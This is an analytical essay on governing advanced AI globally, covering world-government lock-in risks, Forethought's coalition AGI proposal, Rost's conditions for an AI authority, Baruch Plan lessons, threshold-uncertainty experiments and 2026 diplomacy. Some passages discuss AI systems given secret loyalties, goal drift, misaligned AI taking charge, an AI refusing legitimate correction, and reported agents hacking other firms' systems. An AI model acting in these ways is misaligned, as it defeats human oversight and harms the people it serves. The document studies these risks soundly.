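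Caplan's later Econlib post (2008) quotes his estimate of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He admits that this involves guesswork. The figure includes futures in which no world government ever forms, so it understates the risk of creating one. For example, if world government had a 25% chance of emerging, and lasting world totalitarianism were impossible without it, the risk given a world government would be 20%. An authority limited to AI would presumably be less dangerous than a full world government, but nobody knows by how much.

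One reader of the 2005 post replied that a world government would be safer in one respect, because a would-be despot could not use a foreign enemy as an excuse for emergency powers. But an authority over AI could always justify such powers by claiming that someone was secretly building a dangerous system, and outsiders might be unable to check the claim.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman go further than Caplan in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), arguing that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years. Such an institution would have to preserve its goal, keep its staff loyal to that goal and avoid being overthrown. They expect AI to help with all three, and to weaken the forces that have changed or ended governments in the past.

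| What has ended or changed regimes | How this could stop working |
|---|---|
| Foreign invasion and example | A world government has no foreign rivals |
| The ageing and death of leaders | AI systems do not age, and medicine might stop people from ageing |
| New technologies that favour new values | A dominant regime could control new technologies or halt progress |
| Coups and revolutions | Loyal AI systems could replace soldiers and officials |

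The last row may matter most, because rulers depend on other people to carry out their orders. Troops can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials who dislike a policy can delay it, leak it or resign. Replacing them with AI systems that reliably obeyed the ruler would remove both limits, and full automation would also end workers' bargaining power.

Death may do less to end dictatorships than Caplan supposed. Finnveden and his co-authors cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which indicates that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, evidently because most lose power for other reasons. A ruler who never aged would remain vulnerable if he still needed human soldiers, but a loyal AI army might make even a mortal ruler very hard to remove.

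The AI systems could gradually change their goals as they learned. To prevent this, the regime could put each important decision to several systems and follow the majority. If each of five systems had a 1% chance of error and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong about once in 100,000 decisions. Voting would not help if the systems all made the same mistake, but the regime could also consult a fresh copy of the original system. Finnveden and his co-authors think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift.

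Their claim is about what is possible, not what is likely, and it depends on solving alignment. If nobody does, misaligned AI might end up in charge instead. They also see good uses for stability, such as protecting basic rights. An institution could be built to resist every kind of change except a democratic vote.

A regime could become permanent in stages. It could first make itself secure for a few decades, then use that time to prepare to hold power for centuries. Its opponents might therefore never see a clear moment when they had to act or lose the chance for good.

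### How an AI project could become a world government

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note that Forethought describes as closer to work in progress than its usual output, argues that a world government could emerge without anyone planning it. The argument begins with a decision every AGI project must make about who chooses the written principles the AI will follow, settles unclear cases and approves changes. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then have ultimate control over the AI and its successors.

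Suppose AGI soon leads to superintelligence because AI systems rapidly improve AI. The project might then automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. It could choose to share its power, for example by publishing its models, but nobody could force it to. The board would then be a world government in practice, even if it was not described as one in its founding treaty. Forethought accepts that these abilities are speculative.

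Several conditions must hold:

- The project can align its AI, or the board would not control it.
- AI progress is fast enough that others cannot react in time.
- Progress continues long enough to produce an overwhelming advantage.
- The project can do most of the work without outside suppliers.
- No other power takes control of the project or forces it to share.

The last condition depends on who runs the project. A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government has far more force and can watch it, threaten it or take it over. A project run by one government does not have this problem, but other countries could threaten war or withhold equipment for making chips until it shared its models. A group of governments would be harder to stop, because it would have more military power and fewer potential enemies, and it could include the whole chip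 supply chain.

Forethought nevertheless prefers a group of governments, because if one member became authoritarian, the others could resist it. It also prefers governments to companies, since company boards are not designed to govern political power and a chief executive might outwit or ignore them. It recommends that a coalition of democracies run the project under a temporary mandate, with fixed and weighted votes. Other countries would receive major benefits and credible assurances that the project would respect their sovereignty.

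The kind of project Forethought trusts most, one run by a coalition, is also the most likely to become a world government. To use invented figures, suppose a project run by one government has a 20% chance of becoming a world government and, if it does, a 30% chance of turning into an autocracy. The overall risk of an autocratic world government is then 6%. If a coalition's project has a 40% chance of becoming a world government, it is safer only if its chance of then turning autocratic is below 15%. The coalition's internal checks therefore have to be good enough to offset its greater chance of becoming a world government.

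Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar doubt that such checks would hold. They tentatively conclude that merging Western AGI projects into one would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. Competing companies have to sell their best systems to survive, but a single project could choose to stop sharing its own. There would also be fewer outside experts, which would make it easier to hide a secret loyalty in the AI, meaning a disposition to serve one person or group against the rest. Davidson and Hadshar stress that they could be wrong, for example if only a single project could protect its models from theft.

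Forethought's note argues only that each recommended feature becomes more desirable if one takes the possibility of an accidental world government seriously. It does not make a general case for a coalition. Someone who expects AI progress to be slow, or rivals to catch up quickly, has less reason to accept the design.

### The case for excluding other countries

The most contested recommendation is to give authoritarian countries little formal power. Forethought offers three arguments for having a coalition of democracies, rather than all countries, govern the project.

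The first argument is that the United States would not give up enough power for global democracy, and might build AGI alone if others insisted on it. This is plausible, since the United States voted against even the UN's scientific panel on AI. But a government that rejects an advisory panel might also refuse to share control of its most powerful technology with allies, so the argument counts against the coalition too.

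The second is that including everyone would add little. Moving from one ruler to 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while moving from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. Forethought adds that neither arrangement would represent most of those whose interests matter, such as future people and animals.

These ratios are a sensible measure if the aim is a wide range of moral views, since each additional million people will probably add fewer new ones. But if every person has a claim to a say in who rules them, the ratios are a poor measure, because moving from 800 million to 8 billion gives 7.2 billion more people a say, far more than the first step does. Future people cannot vote under either system, but that does not justify excluding living people who can.

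The third argument uses a survey of people in 24 countries. Overall, 64% approved of having a strong leader or the military govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a multilateral AGI project. Forethought infers that global democracy might increase the risk of authoritarian rule.

The gap is large, but the survey asked people about governing their own country, not about an international AI project. Someone may want a strong leader at home and firmly oppose a foreign one. The figures also describe citizens' views, while governments would cast the votes. And 31% is not negligible, so a coalition of established democracies could still contain a member whose voters elect an authoritarian leader.

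The voting rule could matter as much as the membership. As a crude assumption, treat the survey shares as shares of the votes in each body. Under simple majority rule, the authoritarian side would win in the global body with 64% and lose in the coalition with 31%. Under a two-thirds rule, it would fall just short in the global body but could block every decision there, while in the coalition it could neither pass nor block anything. A high threshold can therefore limit what an authoritarian majority does, but cannot make it cooperate.

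Countries facing rule by a project that excludes them might also steal its models, neglect safety to catch up or attack its facilities. The survey does not measure this danger, but Forethought acknowledges it and proposes benefits and assurances in response. Outsiders would find it hard to believe a promise of restraint from a project that could overpower everyone, and they would have no vote with which to enforce it. Members could make the promise more credible by leaving outsiders some means of defence, such as control over essential equipment, though this would also let outsiders obstruct the project.

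The coalition also fits badly with a treaty like MIRI's, which can't limit AI worldwide without China as a founding member. If China helps to enforce the limits, it will probably want a say in the only project allowed to exceed them. Negotiators could offer China an equal role in inspection and a veto over dangerous training runs without giving it control of the AI, but China might not accept that.

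### Votes and temporary mandates

Forethought rejects one vote per person because AGI could make populations grow very quickly, through digital citizens or artificial wombs. Suppose three countries have 300, 200 and 100 million people. If the smallest adds 600 million digital citizens, it has 700 million of the 1.2 billion votes, or 58%. Fixing each country's share of the vote removes the incentive to do this.

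Under one vote per country, around 100 small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. Weighted votes would be fairer and more acceptable to the US government. But initially fair weights become unfair as populations change, and Forethought concedes that this problem remains. If two countries start with equal populations and equal votes, and one quadruples its population, each of its citizens will have a quarter of the influence of a citizen in the other.

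A temporary mandate would let members correct such problems. Forethought suggests a binding agreement to renegotiate after a set number of years, as happened with the satellite organisation Intelsat. Members would know more by then and could ask advanced AI to help design a permanent arrangement.

Members' willingness to compromise depends heavily on what happens if the renegotiation fails. If the old rules continue, members with more than their fair share of votes have a reason to block a deal. If the project must close, those members have a reason to compromise, but a country that hosts the computers might keep them. A deadline also does little good if the project becomes overwhelmingly powerful before then. Members could reduce this risk by agreeing to renegotiate at a set date or when the project reaches an AI capability threshold, whichever comes first. Outsiders would need to test for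 the threshold, because the board would have a motive to deny that the project had reached it.

### If the authority is itself an AI

The rulers discussed so far have been people who use AI. A superintelligent system might also hold authority directly, perhaps because governments trust it more than they trust each other to check compliance with a treaty. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines a version with many protections. The AI would have a limited task and face regular votes on whether to keep it. Human institutions could suspend or dissolve it, and lower levels of government would keep all their other powers. Rost also assumes the AI is trying to do its job.

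He judges it by six conditions, each of which he considers necessary.

| Condition | What it requires | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can assess the reasons for its decisions | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Accountability | People can see what it does, demand reasons and impose penalties | Failure that better technology might fix |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Failure that better technology might fix, though this is disputed |
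| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its power | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It decides only what lower levels cannot handle | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
| Resilience | The wider system survives if it breaks down | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |

A failure is structural if it comes from the gap in ability between the AI and the people it governs, or from having a single AI at the top, and so would appear in every version of the scheme. On legitimacy, Rost distinguishes reasoning people cannot see from reasoning they could see but not follow. Researchers might solve the first problem with better tools, but the second would remain, because an AI limited to arguments people can follow would lose much of the advantage they chose it for.

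The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed a demanding idea of freedom called non-domination. People are dominated if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. A kind superintelligence would therefore still dominate people who had no practical means of overruling it. The usual remedy is to reform the institution, but here the problem is the gap in ability between the superintelligence and the people it governs.

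Subsidiarity fails because the AI's task would keep growing. Legislatures would hand over more work because the AI did it better, crises would give it reasons to exceed its mandate, and the boundaries between problems are unclear. Existing protections against this are weak even among humans. National parliaments in the European Union can object that a proposed law should be left to member states. In 2012, twelve of them triggered a formal review for the first time, and the European Commission withdrew its proposal. But the review did not oblige the Commission to do so, and the Commission said its reason was a lack of political support.

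Resilience fails because everything depends on one system. Rost thinks that several AI systems checking each other might solve this problem, and that courts enforcing the limits of the mandate might help with subsidiarity. He knows of no comparable remedy for the failures of legitimacy and non-domination.

His most useful finding is that several checks could fail together. A central bank may explain its decisions poorly, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint a different one. These checks work separately because legislators, with help from their own economists, can judge the bank's performance. If an AI were far more capable than all its overseers, they could not reliably judge its explanations or results, or know whether a penalty had worked. A constitution might then list many checks that all depended on the same ability, which the overseers lacked.

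One objection is that Rost uses standards designed for human democracy, so a superhuman ruler is bound to fail them. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, and that the failures reveal political theory's assumption that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. This is a fair reply, but treating every condition as necessary is still severe, since by his own account existing institutions do not fully satisfy all six.

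The argument is also weaker for tasks whose results people can check. If an AI reports a hidden data centre, inspectors can visit the address without understanding how the AI found it. But they cannot as easily check whether it has reported every data centre it found. An AI with little authority could therefore be a useful investigator, provided people also searched without it. Rost himself suggests limiting such systems to areas where people can judge the outcomes.

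### Safeguards and what they cost

Each safeguard against misrule also gives opponents of AI control a way to weaken the authority. The separation of powers is the clearest example. Suppose three independent bodies each have a 10% chance of falling under the control of people who would abuse the authority's powers and block its proper work.

| Rule for taking action | Chance that captured bodies can abuse power | Chance that they can block proper action |
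|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 10% | 10% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 27% |
| Any two must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Requiring unanimity almost rules out abuse but makes obstruction much easier. The two-out-of-three rule is better than a single body on both counts, so reducing the risk of tyranny does not always make obstruction much more likely. But the figures hold only if the bodies fail independently. If all three relied on the same AI model, and the model had a 10% chance of containing a secret loyalty, the chance of abuse could be 10% under every rule. The bodies would need different models, preferably from different suppliers.

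Formal separation may also not survive. Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks and balances. Dividing physical control is a partial answer. Several countries could each hold part of a digital key needed to run the most powerful model, much like Deudney's divided launch codes. This would work only while nobody could copy the model or remove the lock, and a country that withheld its part could shut down a project that was protecting everyone.

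Outside auditors could look for secret loyalties, check who can give the AI orders and compare what the authority reports with what it does. They would need their own experts, computers and income, because the authority could easily silence auditors it pays and can dismiss. Internal oversight offices are a weak substitute. *Horizontal Accountability in Intergovernmental Organizations* (2008) notes that many international bodies had recently set up such offices, and that scandals then revealed serious flaws in their design. But auditors with enough access to expose abuse could also steal a model or tell a secret project how inspectors find hidden chips. Giving several teams access to different parts of the system would limit what any one of them could leak, though none might see the whole system.

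As a further safeguard, developers could train the AI to refuse orders that broke the authority's charter, such as an order to arrest the opposition. This would restore something like the check that rulers face when soldiers refuse to fire. But an AI that refuses illegitimate orders might also refuse a legitimate correction if its developers had given it the wrong values. A narrow list of forbidden acts would be less dangerous than a general instruction to defend the charter, because people could still change most of the AI's behaviour, but it would leave more loopholes for a clever ruler.

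If an authority's powers expire on a set date, people can remove a bad authority by not renewing them. Ancient Rome's dictators could serve for at most six months and had to preserve the existing constitution. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost points out that such limits depended on a community that could punish a dictator who stayed past his term, and that modern emergency powers have tended to expand and persist.

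Suppose an authority must win renewal every five years. A sound authority with a 90% chance each time has a 59% chance of winning five renewals in a row, while a captured one with a 50% chance each time has only a 3% chance. Expiry would remove most captured authorities, but also many sound ones. If the captured authority controls the information voters receive and also wins 90% of the time, it is as likely to survive as the sound one.

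Expiry also helps anyone willing to wait, such as a company that collects chips and prepares a forbidden training run for the day the mandate ends. Giving each power its own expiry date would reduce this problem. The right to use force could expire within weeks, much as emergency changes to the cap expire after 30 days under the MIRI agreement, while the chip register continued for years. A lapse would then weaken the authority, but the world could still track the chips.

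The right to leave a country protects people even when they cannot change its rulers. Under a world government, people harmed by its policies could not "vote with their feet", as the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* puts it. An authority confined to AI would leave people free to move between countries with different laws, but only their governments could take them out of its reach, by leaving the treaty. Countries outside the treaty could shelter critics and show that another system works, and Caplan thought totalitarian regimes could not survive such examples indefinitely, but these countries could also shelter the AI project that the authority exists to stop.

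## How states join, stay out and leave

The closest precedent for a global authority over AI is a plan the United States put to the United Nations in June 1946. The Americans, who then had the world's only atomic bombs, offered to give them up once an international body controlled the technology. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the episode for lessons about AI and other powerful technologies.

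### The Baruch Plan

The plan began as a report to the US State Department by a group of consultants under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They assumed that inspecting national programmes would not be enough, so they proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority that would own all mining and refining of the raw materials for bombs and have a monopoly on every activity with military uses. Countries could still run nuclear power plants, but only with a licence and fuel from the authority.

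The consultants also wanted to spread the authority's plants across several countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country could seize most of them if the arrangement broke down.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States in the negotiations, made the plan tougher and friendlier to business. Private companies would do the mining and refining, and the authority would own or manage only activities that could threaten world security. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no Security Council member could veto it.

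The two sides also disagreed about who should act first. Baruch wanted to start with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs until a later stage. The Soviets would have revealed secrets first, and the Americans could have left halfway through with little lost. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, punish violations under their own laws and keep the Security Council veto. The United States would have disarmed before it had any reason to trust the inspections.

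Baruch fought hardest over the veto, but Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless. If a great power broke the agreement, the only real sanction was the threat of war, which other countries could make with or without a vote. The same would be true if a great power broke one of the proposed AI treaties, even one that let a majority outvote the United States or China.

In December 1946, ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. By then neither superpower was negotiating seriously. The US administration had lost hope by mid-1946 and continued mainly for propaganda, and the Soviets also hoped to learn about the American bomb programme. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had more than enough reasons to fail, including mistrust that had been growing since early 1945 and conflicting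 interests around the world. The United States and the Soviet Union together had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

### What carries over to AI

The dispute about who goes first would return in any treaty on AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a study concluding that the Soviets saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. China could say the same of a limit on AI. The United States has three quarters of the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers and China has 15%, so the United States would enter the agreement with a fivefold advantage and would still have it if the agreement collapsed.

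The MIRI draft avoids Baruch's mistake by having both countries move their chips into monitored facilities within the same 120 days, but it leaves the imbalance in place. Oppenheimer's group would have spread the facilities across countries, which for AI would mean moving American chips abroad. It is hard to imagine the US government agreeing to that.

The consultants also wrongly believed that the authority could "denature" nuclear fuel so that nobody could make a bomb from it. Under the plan, countries would have received supposedly harmless fuel that they could have used in weapons. A compute cap depends on a similar belief, that nobody can build superintelligence with less than a certain amount of computation. A treaty therefore needs a way to correct its technical assumptions after states have joined, even though some of them may benefit from the error.

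In other respects AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons. Governments owned the early nuclear industry, which had little commercial value, while private companies develop AI and sell it worldwide. Nuclear tests are also easier to detect from abroad than AI development. A country that can retaliate after any attack gains little from more warheads, but there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. In 1946 people had already seen what happened to Hiroshima, whereas the worst dangers of AI are still theoretical.

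Zaidi and Dafoe also list a few differences that help, writing in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than in 1946 and that their relations were less zero-sum. They warn against drawing conclusions from the outcome alone, because this is a single case and one large shock could have changed it. The disputes are better evidence, since the same incentives would exist today.

### Experiments with an unknown threshold

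Negotiators in 1946 knew what they were trying to prevent, but nobody knows how much further AI development would be too much. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, the economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that this kind of ignorance can destroy cooperation. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten for an experiment about climate change, without telling them that was the subject.

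Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Each chip earned every group member €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, everyone lost a larger sum. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but the pledges were not binding.

In the basic version, the students knew that they needed 150 chips and would otherwise lose €15 each. In other versions, after the students had bought their chips, a spinning wheel set the loss (between €10 and €20), the number of chips needed (between 100 and 200), or both.

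| What the students did not know | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The number of chips needed | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Students who did not know the threshold proposed and pledged more than the others but bought about half as much. Their larger proposals were in the group's interest. If all ten had bought every chip they could, each would have finished €14 better off than if nobody had bought any.

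The reason is that each student paid the full price of a chip but received only part of the benefit. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 it earns. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of *R* chips, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by 1/*R*, which is worth €15/*R* to the buyer. A selfish student whose group is on course for safety therefore keeps buying only if

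15/*R* ≥ 0.95, or *R* ≤ 15.8.

With a range of 100 chips, the extra chip is worth only €0.20 to its buyer, including the €0.05. It is worth €2 to the group, twice its price, but nobody wants to pay for it.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested whether cooperation breaks down at about that point. It compared five ranges, with 100 students for each.

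| Chips needed | Width of range | Groups that were certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 (the others had at least a 30% chance) | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | None | 18% |

The first and last rows match the 2012 results and probably come from the same groups, so they are not an independent replication. The three rows between them are more informative. Widening the range from 10 chips to 20 turned partial success into complete failure, as the formula predicts.

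For AI, this suggests that slightly better forecasts will not be enough to get states to cooperate. Estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient differ widely, and nobody has a comparable estimate of where superintelligence begins. Evidence that halved the range of estimates could still leave it far too wide for states to cooperate.

The formula also gives a reason for hope, because cooperation can survive a wider range when the potential loss is larger. If each student stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the limit would be 158 chips, and even the widest range in the experiment would fall below it. Governments that believed they were risking human extinction might therefore cooperate without knowing where the threshold was. But many governments doubt that such a threshold exists. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* notes that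 groups facing an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than groups facing none, so even a vague warning may help if people believe it.

Games in which students play for a few euros are limited evidence about how states behave. They isolate an incentive that governments also face, and show that ordinary people respond to it even when they can talk first. But the students were equal and anonymous, and could not punish anyone who broke a pledge. States are very unequal, and they can impose sanctions, pay each other and negotiate again next year. In the experiment, nine generous students could partly make up for a selfish one, while a single country that builds a dangerous AI can undo everyone else's restraint. The two failures in the basic version came closest to this, because in each one a student bought far fewer chips than promised.

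Barrett and Dannenberg's remedy is to penalise countries that stay out, whatever the threshold turns out to be. Countries in the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries outside it. A country that would lose more from such restrictions than it would gain by free riding will want to join, as long as it expects others to join too. The MIRI agreement's restriction on chips for outsiders would work the same way, though it would put little pressure on a country that makes its own chips.

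### What states had agreed by December 2026

Governments talked about AI more in 2026 than ever before, but made few commitments. In July the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. The same month, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 28 other countries. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. China describes the organization's aim as promoting cooperation and global governance, which would not by itself allow the organization to stop anyone from training a model.

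At the General Assembly in September, Trump rejected any global scheme to control AI. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, took a middle position. He thought it was too late to ask for a pause but wanted institutions that could set safeguards and standards (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). His models were the international agreements on climate change and the law of the sea (Prokerala, *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks*, 2026). These are discouraging precedents for binding the United States, which never ratified the law of the sea convention and has twice left the Paris climate agreement.

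A week after his speech, Trump signed the White House accord with six AI companies. Besides accepting audits, the companies agreed to try to stop their AI from hacking into other systems. Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution" and said he might set up a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord has moral rather than legal force, as the headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) indicates.

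The year's last large meeting took place in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by independent oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and help for countries that cannot afford to apply them. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it.

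His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had already lowered expectations. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said before the summit, in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Countries would use the framework to build their own safety institutions. Many would start with almost nothing, since low-income countries have six computer security incident response teams and high-income countries have 500.

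| Body or commitment | Who takes part | Can it bind states or companies? |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | No, it gives advice |
| UN Global Dialogue | UN member states | No, it is a forum |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding states | Members have signed a treaty, but its stated aim is cooperation |
| Norway and Finland's call for control of frontier AI | 32 states and the European Commission | No |
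| Paris Call for AI Security | 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders | No, though President Macron wants to make it a condition of market access |
| White House accord | Six companies | No, it is voluntary |
| Guterres's framework | Nobody yet | No, by design |
| UN Security Council | 15 states | Yes, but five of them have a veto |

The Security Council is the only existing body that can impose obligations on every country, and the United States and China can each veto them. A global authority would therefore need a new treaty or a change of mind by both governments. Analysts disagree about what might bring either about, and about whether states will settle for a different arrangement.

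### Agreement after a crisis

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. Events in the 1940s partly support this. Zaidi and Dafoe find that proposals which would normally seem naive can become official policy when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and people feel that ordinary politics has failed. Both conditions held after the Second World War, and the United States seriously considered giving up its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

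But Hiroshima also led the Soviet Union to speed up its bomb project and Britain to restart its own. A disaster that shows a technology's danger also shows its power. The opportunity was also brief. Oppenheimer's group finished its report seven months after Hiroshima, Baruch presented his plan three months later, and by then the US administration was already losing hope. Governments that want to use a crisis would need a treaty and trained inspectors ready beforehand.

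The events of 2026 are a small test of the argument. After OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems, 55% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said it would be good to slow AI development. The White House responded with a voluntary accord. The incidents may have been too mild to prompt stronger action, but a worse one may come too late for governments to act. Suppose each serious accident has a 20% chance of being irreversible. Governments that act after the first accident have an 80% chance of acting in time, but the chance falls to 51% if it takes three accidents to persuade them.

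An authority founded after a crisis could begin with strong powers and wide support, but its founders would probably design it to prevent the disaster they had just seen. A treaty written after a swarm of AI agents escaped might barely cover engineered viruses. Support would fade while the burden of compliance stayed the same. If a major member then left, the authority would still have its inspectors and register of chips, but the remaining members might not accept strict limits for long while a rival ignored them. The authority should therefore use its first years for work that is hard to reverse, such as bringing existing chips into monitored facilities.

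### A US–China core

The United States and China could instead agree on limits first, with other countries joining later, as the MIRI agreement proposes. The two countries have about 90% of the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers, so they could achieve a great deal on their own. Other countries would then have a strong reason to join, because most of them depend on the two for chips or models.

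Arms control offers some encouragement. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union, which had failed to agree on international ownership of atomic energy in 1946, signed their first limits on strategic weapons in Moscow. *The Baruch Plan*, a study published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, presented the earlier failure as a lesson for the next round of strategic arms talks. The 1972 agreements were much narrower than Baruch's plan. Each side kept its weapons and monitored the other with its own satellites, so neither had to trust an international body.

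So far the two countries have not gone beyond their narrow agreement on AI incidents. The Express Tribune calls international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while they compete for the lead. Smaller countries might also resent rules that two powers wrote for them. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the Bridgetown summit that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. She wants buyers of AI to have a "kill switch", the right to cut off a company's models in an emergency. A country could demand this right in its contracts without joining a treaty, although Balakrishnan doubts that even an AI's creator has absolute control over the switch.

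Under this arrangement, a global authority could compare the US and Chinese chip registers, help with inspections and keep third countries from starting dangerous projects. The arrangement would be most vulnerable to one of its two founders leaving. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty continued for everyone else after North Korea left in 2003, but if the US or China left this agreement, the other would have little reason to keep its own limits, and the arrangement would probably end. That might make each of them reluctant to leave, since neither could hope to race ahead while the other stayed bound.

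A treaty could require notice before a member leaves. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required six months' notice, which the United States gave before withdrawing in 2002. But notice gives little protection if the chips stay in the country. By MIRI's figures, a government that expelled the inspectors and kept 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the cap, in about 12 days. For notice to give more protection, the two countries would have to keep some of their chips where neither could seize them quickly, much as Oppenheimer's group wanted to do with reactors.

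### Competing blocs

States might instead gather around rival leaders, each with its own rules, such as China with its organisation in Shanghai and France with the Paris Call. Macron's proposal to make the call's principles a condition of market access would give companies and their governments a reason to choose a side, much like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol.

The division is not yet sharp. Guterres attended the signing in Shanghai, and the organisers in Bridgetown expected both a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend. The American government is also not clearly part of a Western bloc, since it prefers voluntary agreements with its own companies to international rules. Countries can support several initiatives at once as long as none requires exclusive loyalty.

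If the blocs hardened, a global authority could not set limits for all of them. It might still collect reports of accidents, help the blocs recognise each other's safety tests and check a few of the promises they make to each other. Xinhua reports that Guterres asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, which rival blocs could agree to without accepting common rules. The authority would be most useful if the blocs trusted it to establish facts, so it would need staff from each of them.

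A country's departure would do less damage in a system of blocs than in a two-country agreement, because one bloc can lose a member without affecting the others. How much damage it does depends on which country leaves. If the United States left a Western bloc, the remaining members would lose most of their computing power and would be regulating an industry located mainly outside the bloc. A smaller country could threaten to join a rival bloc unless its own relaxed the rules. The comparison between one institution and many includes whether blocs should accept weaker rules to keep more members.

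### Deterrence by sabotage

The last account does not depend on an agreement. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state which tried to dominate the world with AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals could begin with spying and covert cyber-attacks that spoil a training run, then move on to open cyber-attacks and, if those failed, bomb data centres. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from trying to dominate. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the AI superpowers are already in this position, and recommend making it more stable by spelling out the steps of escalation and building data centres far from cities.

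A state will carry out such a threat only if attacking looks better than waiting. Let *p* be the chance that the rival's project will give it lasting dominance, *L* the loss this would cause and *C* the expected cost of retaliation, and assume that the attack would work. The state attacks if

*p* × *L* > *C*.

If *L* is 100 and *C* is 5, as it might be against a weak country, any chance of dominance above 5% is enough to justify an attack. Against a nuclear power, *C* might be 60, and the state would wait until the chance was above 60%. The 2025 air strikes on Iran are therefore weak evidence of whether the "protective actions" in the MIRI agreement would deter the United States or China. Covert sabotage is a more believable threat against them because it is less likely to start a war, but it would also do less lasting damage.

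The rival's own calculation depends on knowing what would trigger sabotage. Barrett and Dannenberg describe a natural catastrophe as a punishment that stops deterring people when they do not know what will trigger it. Sabotage has the same weakness, because an ordinary training run and a bid for dominance may look alike from outside, and *p* may rise a little with each new model without any single step seeming worth a war. A nervous government might attack a harmless project, while a cautious one might wait until the rival had copied its model to too many sites for an attack to stop it. Cheaper training would weaken deterrence further, because small or scattered projects are harder to find and destroy than a few enormous data centres.

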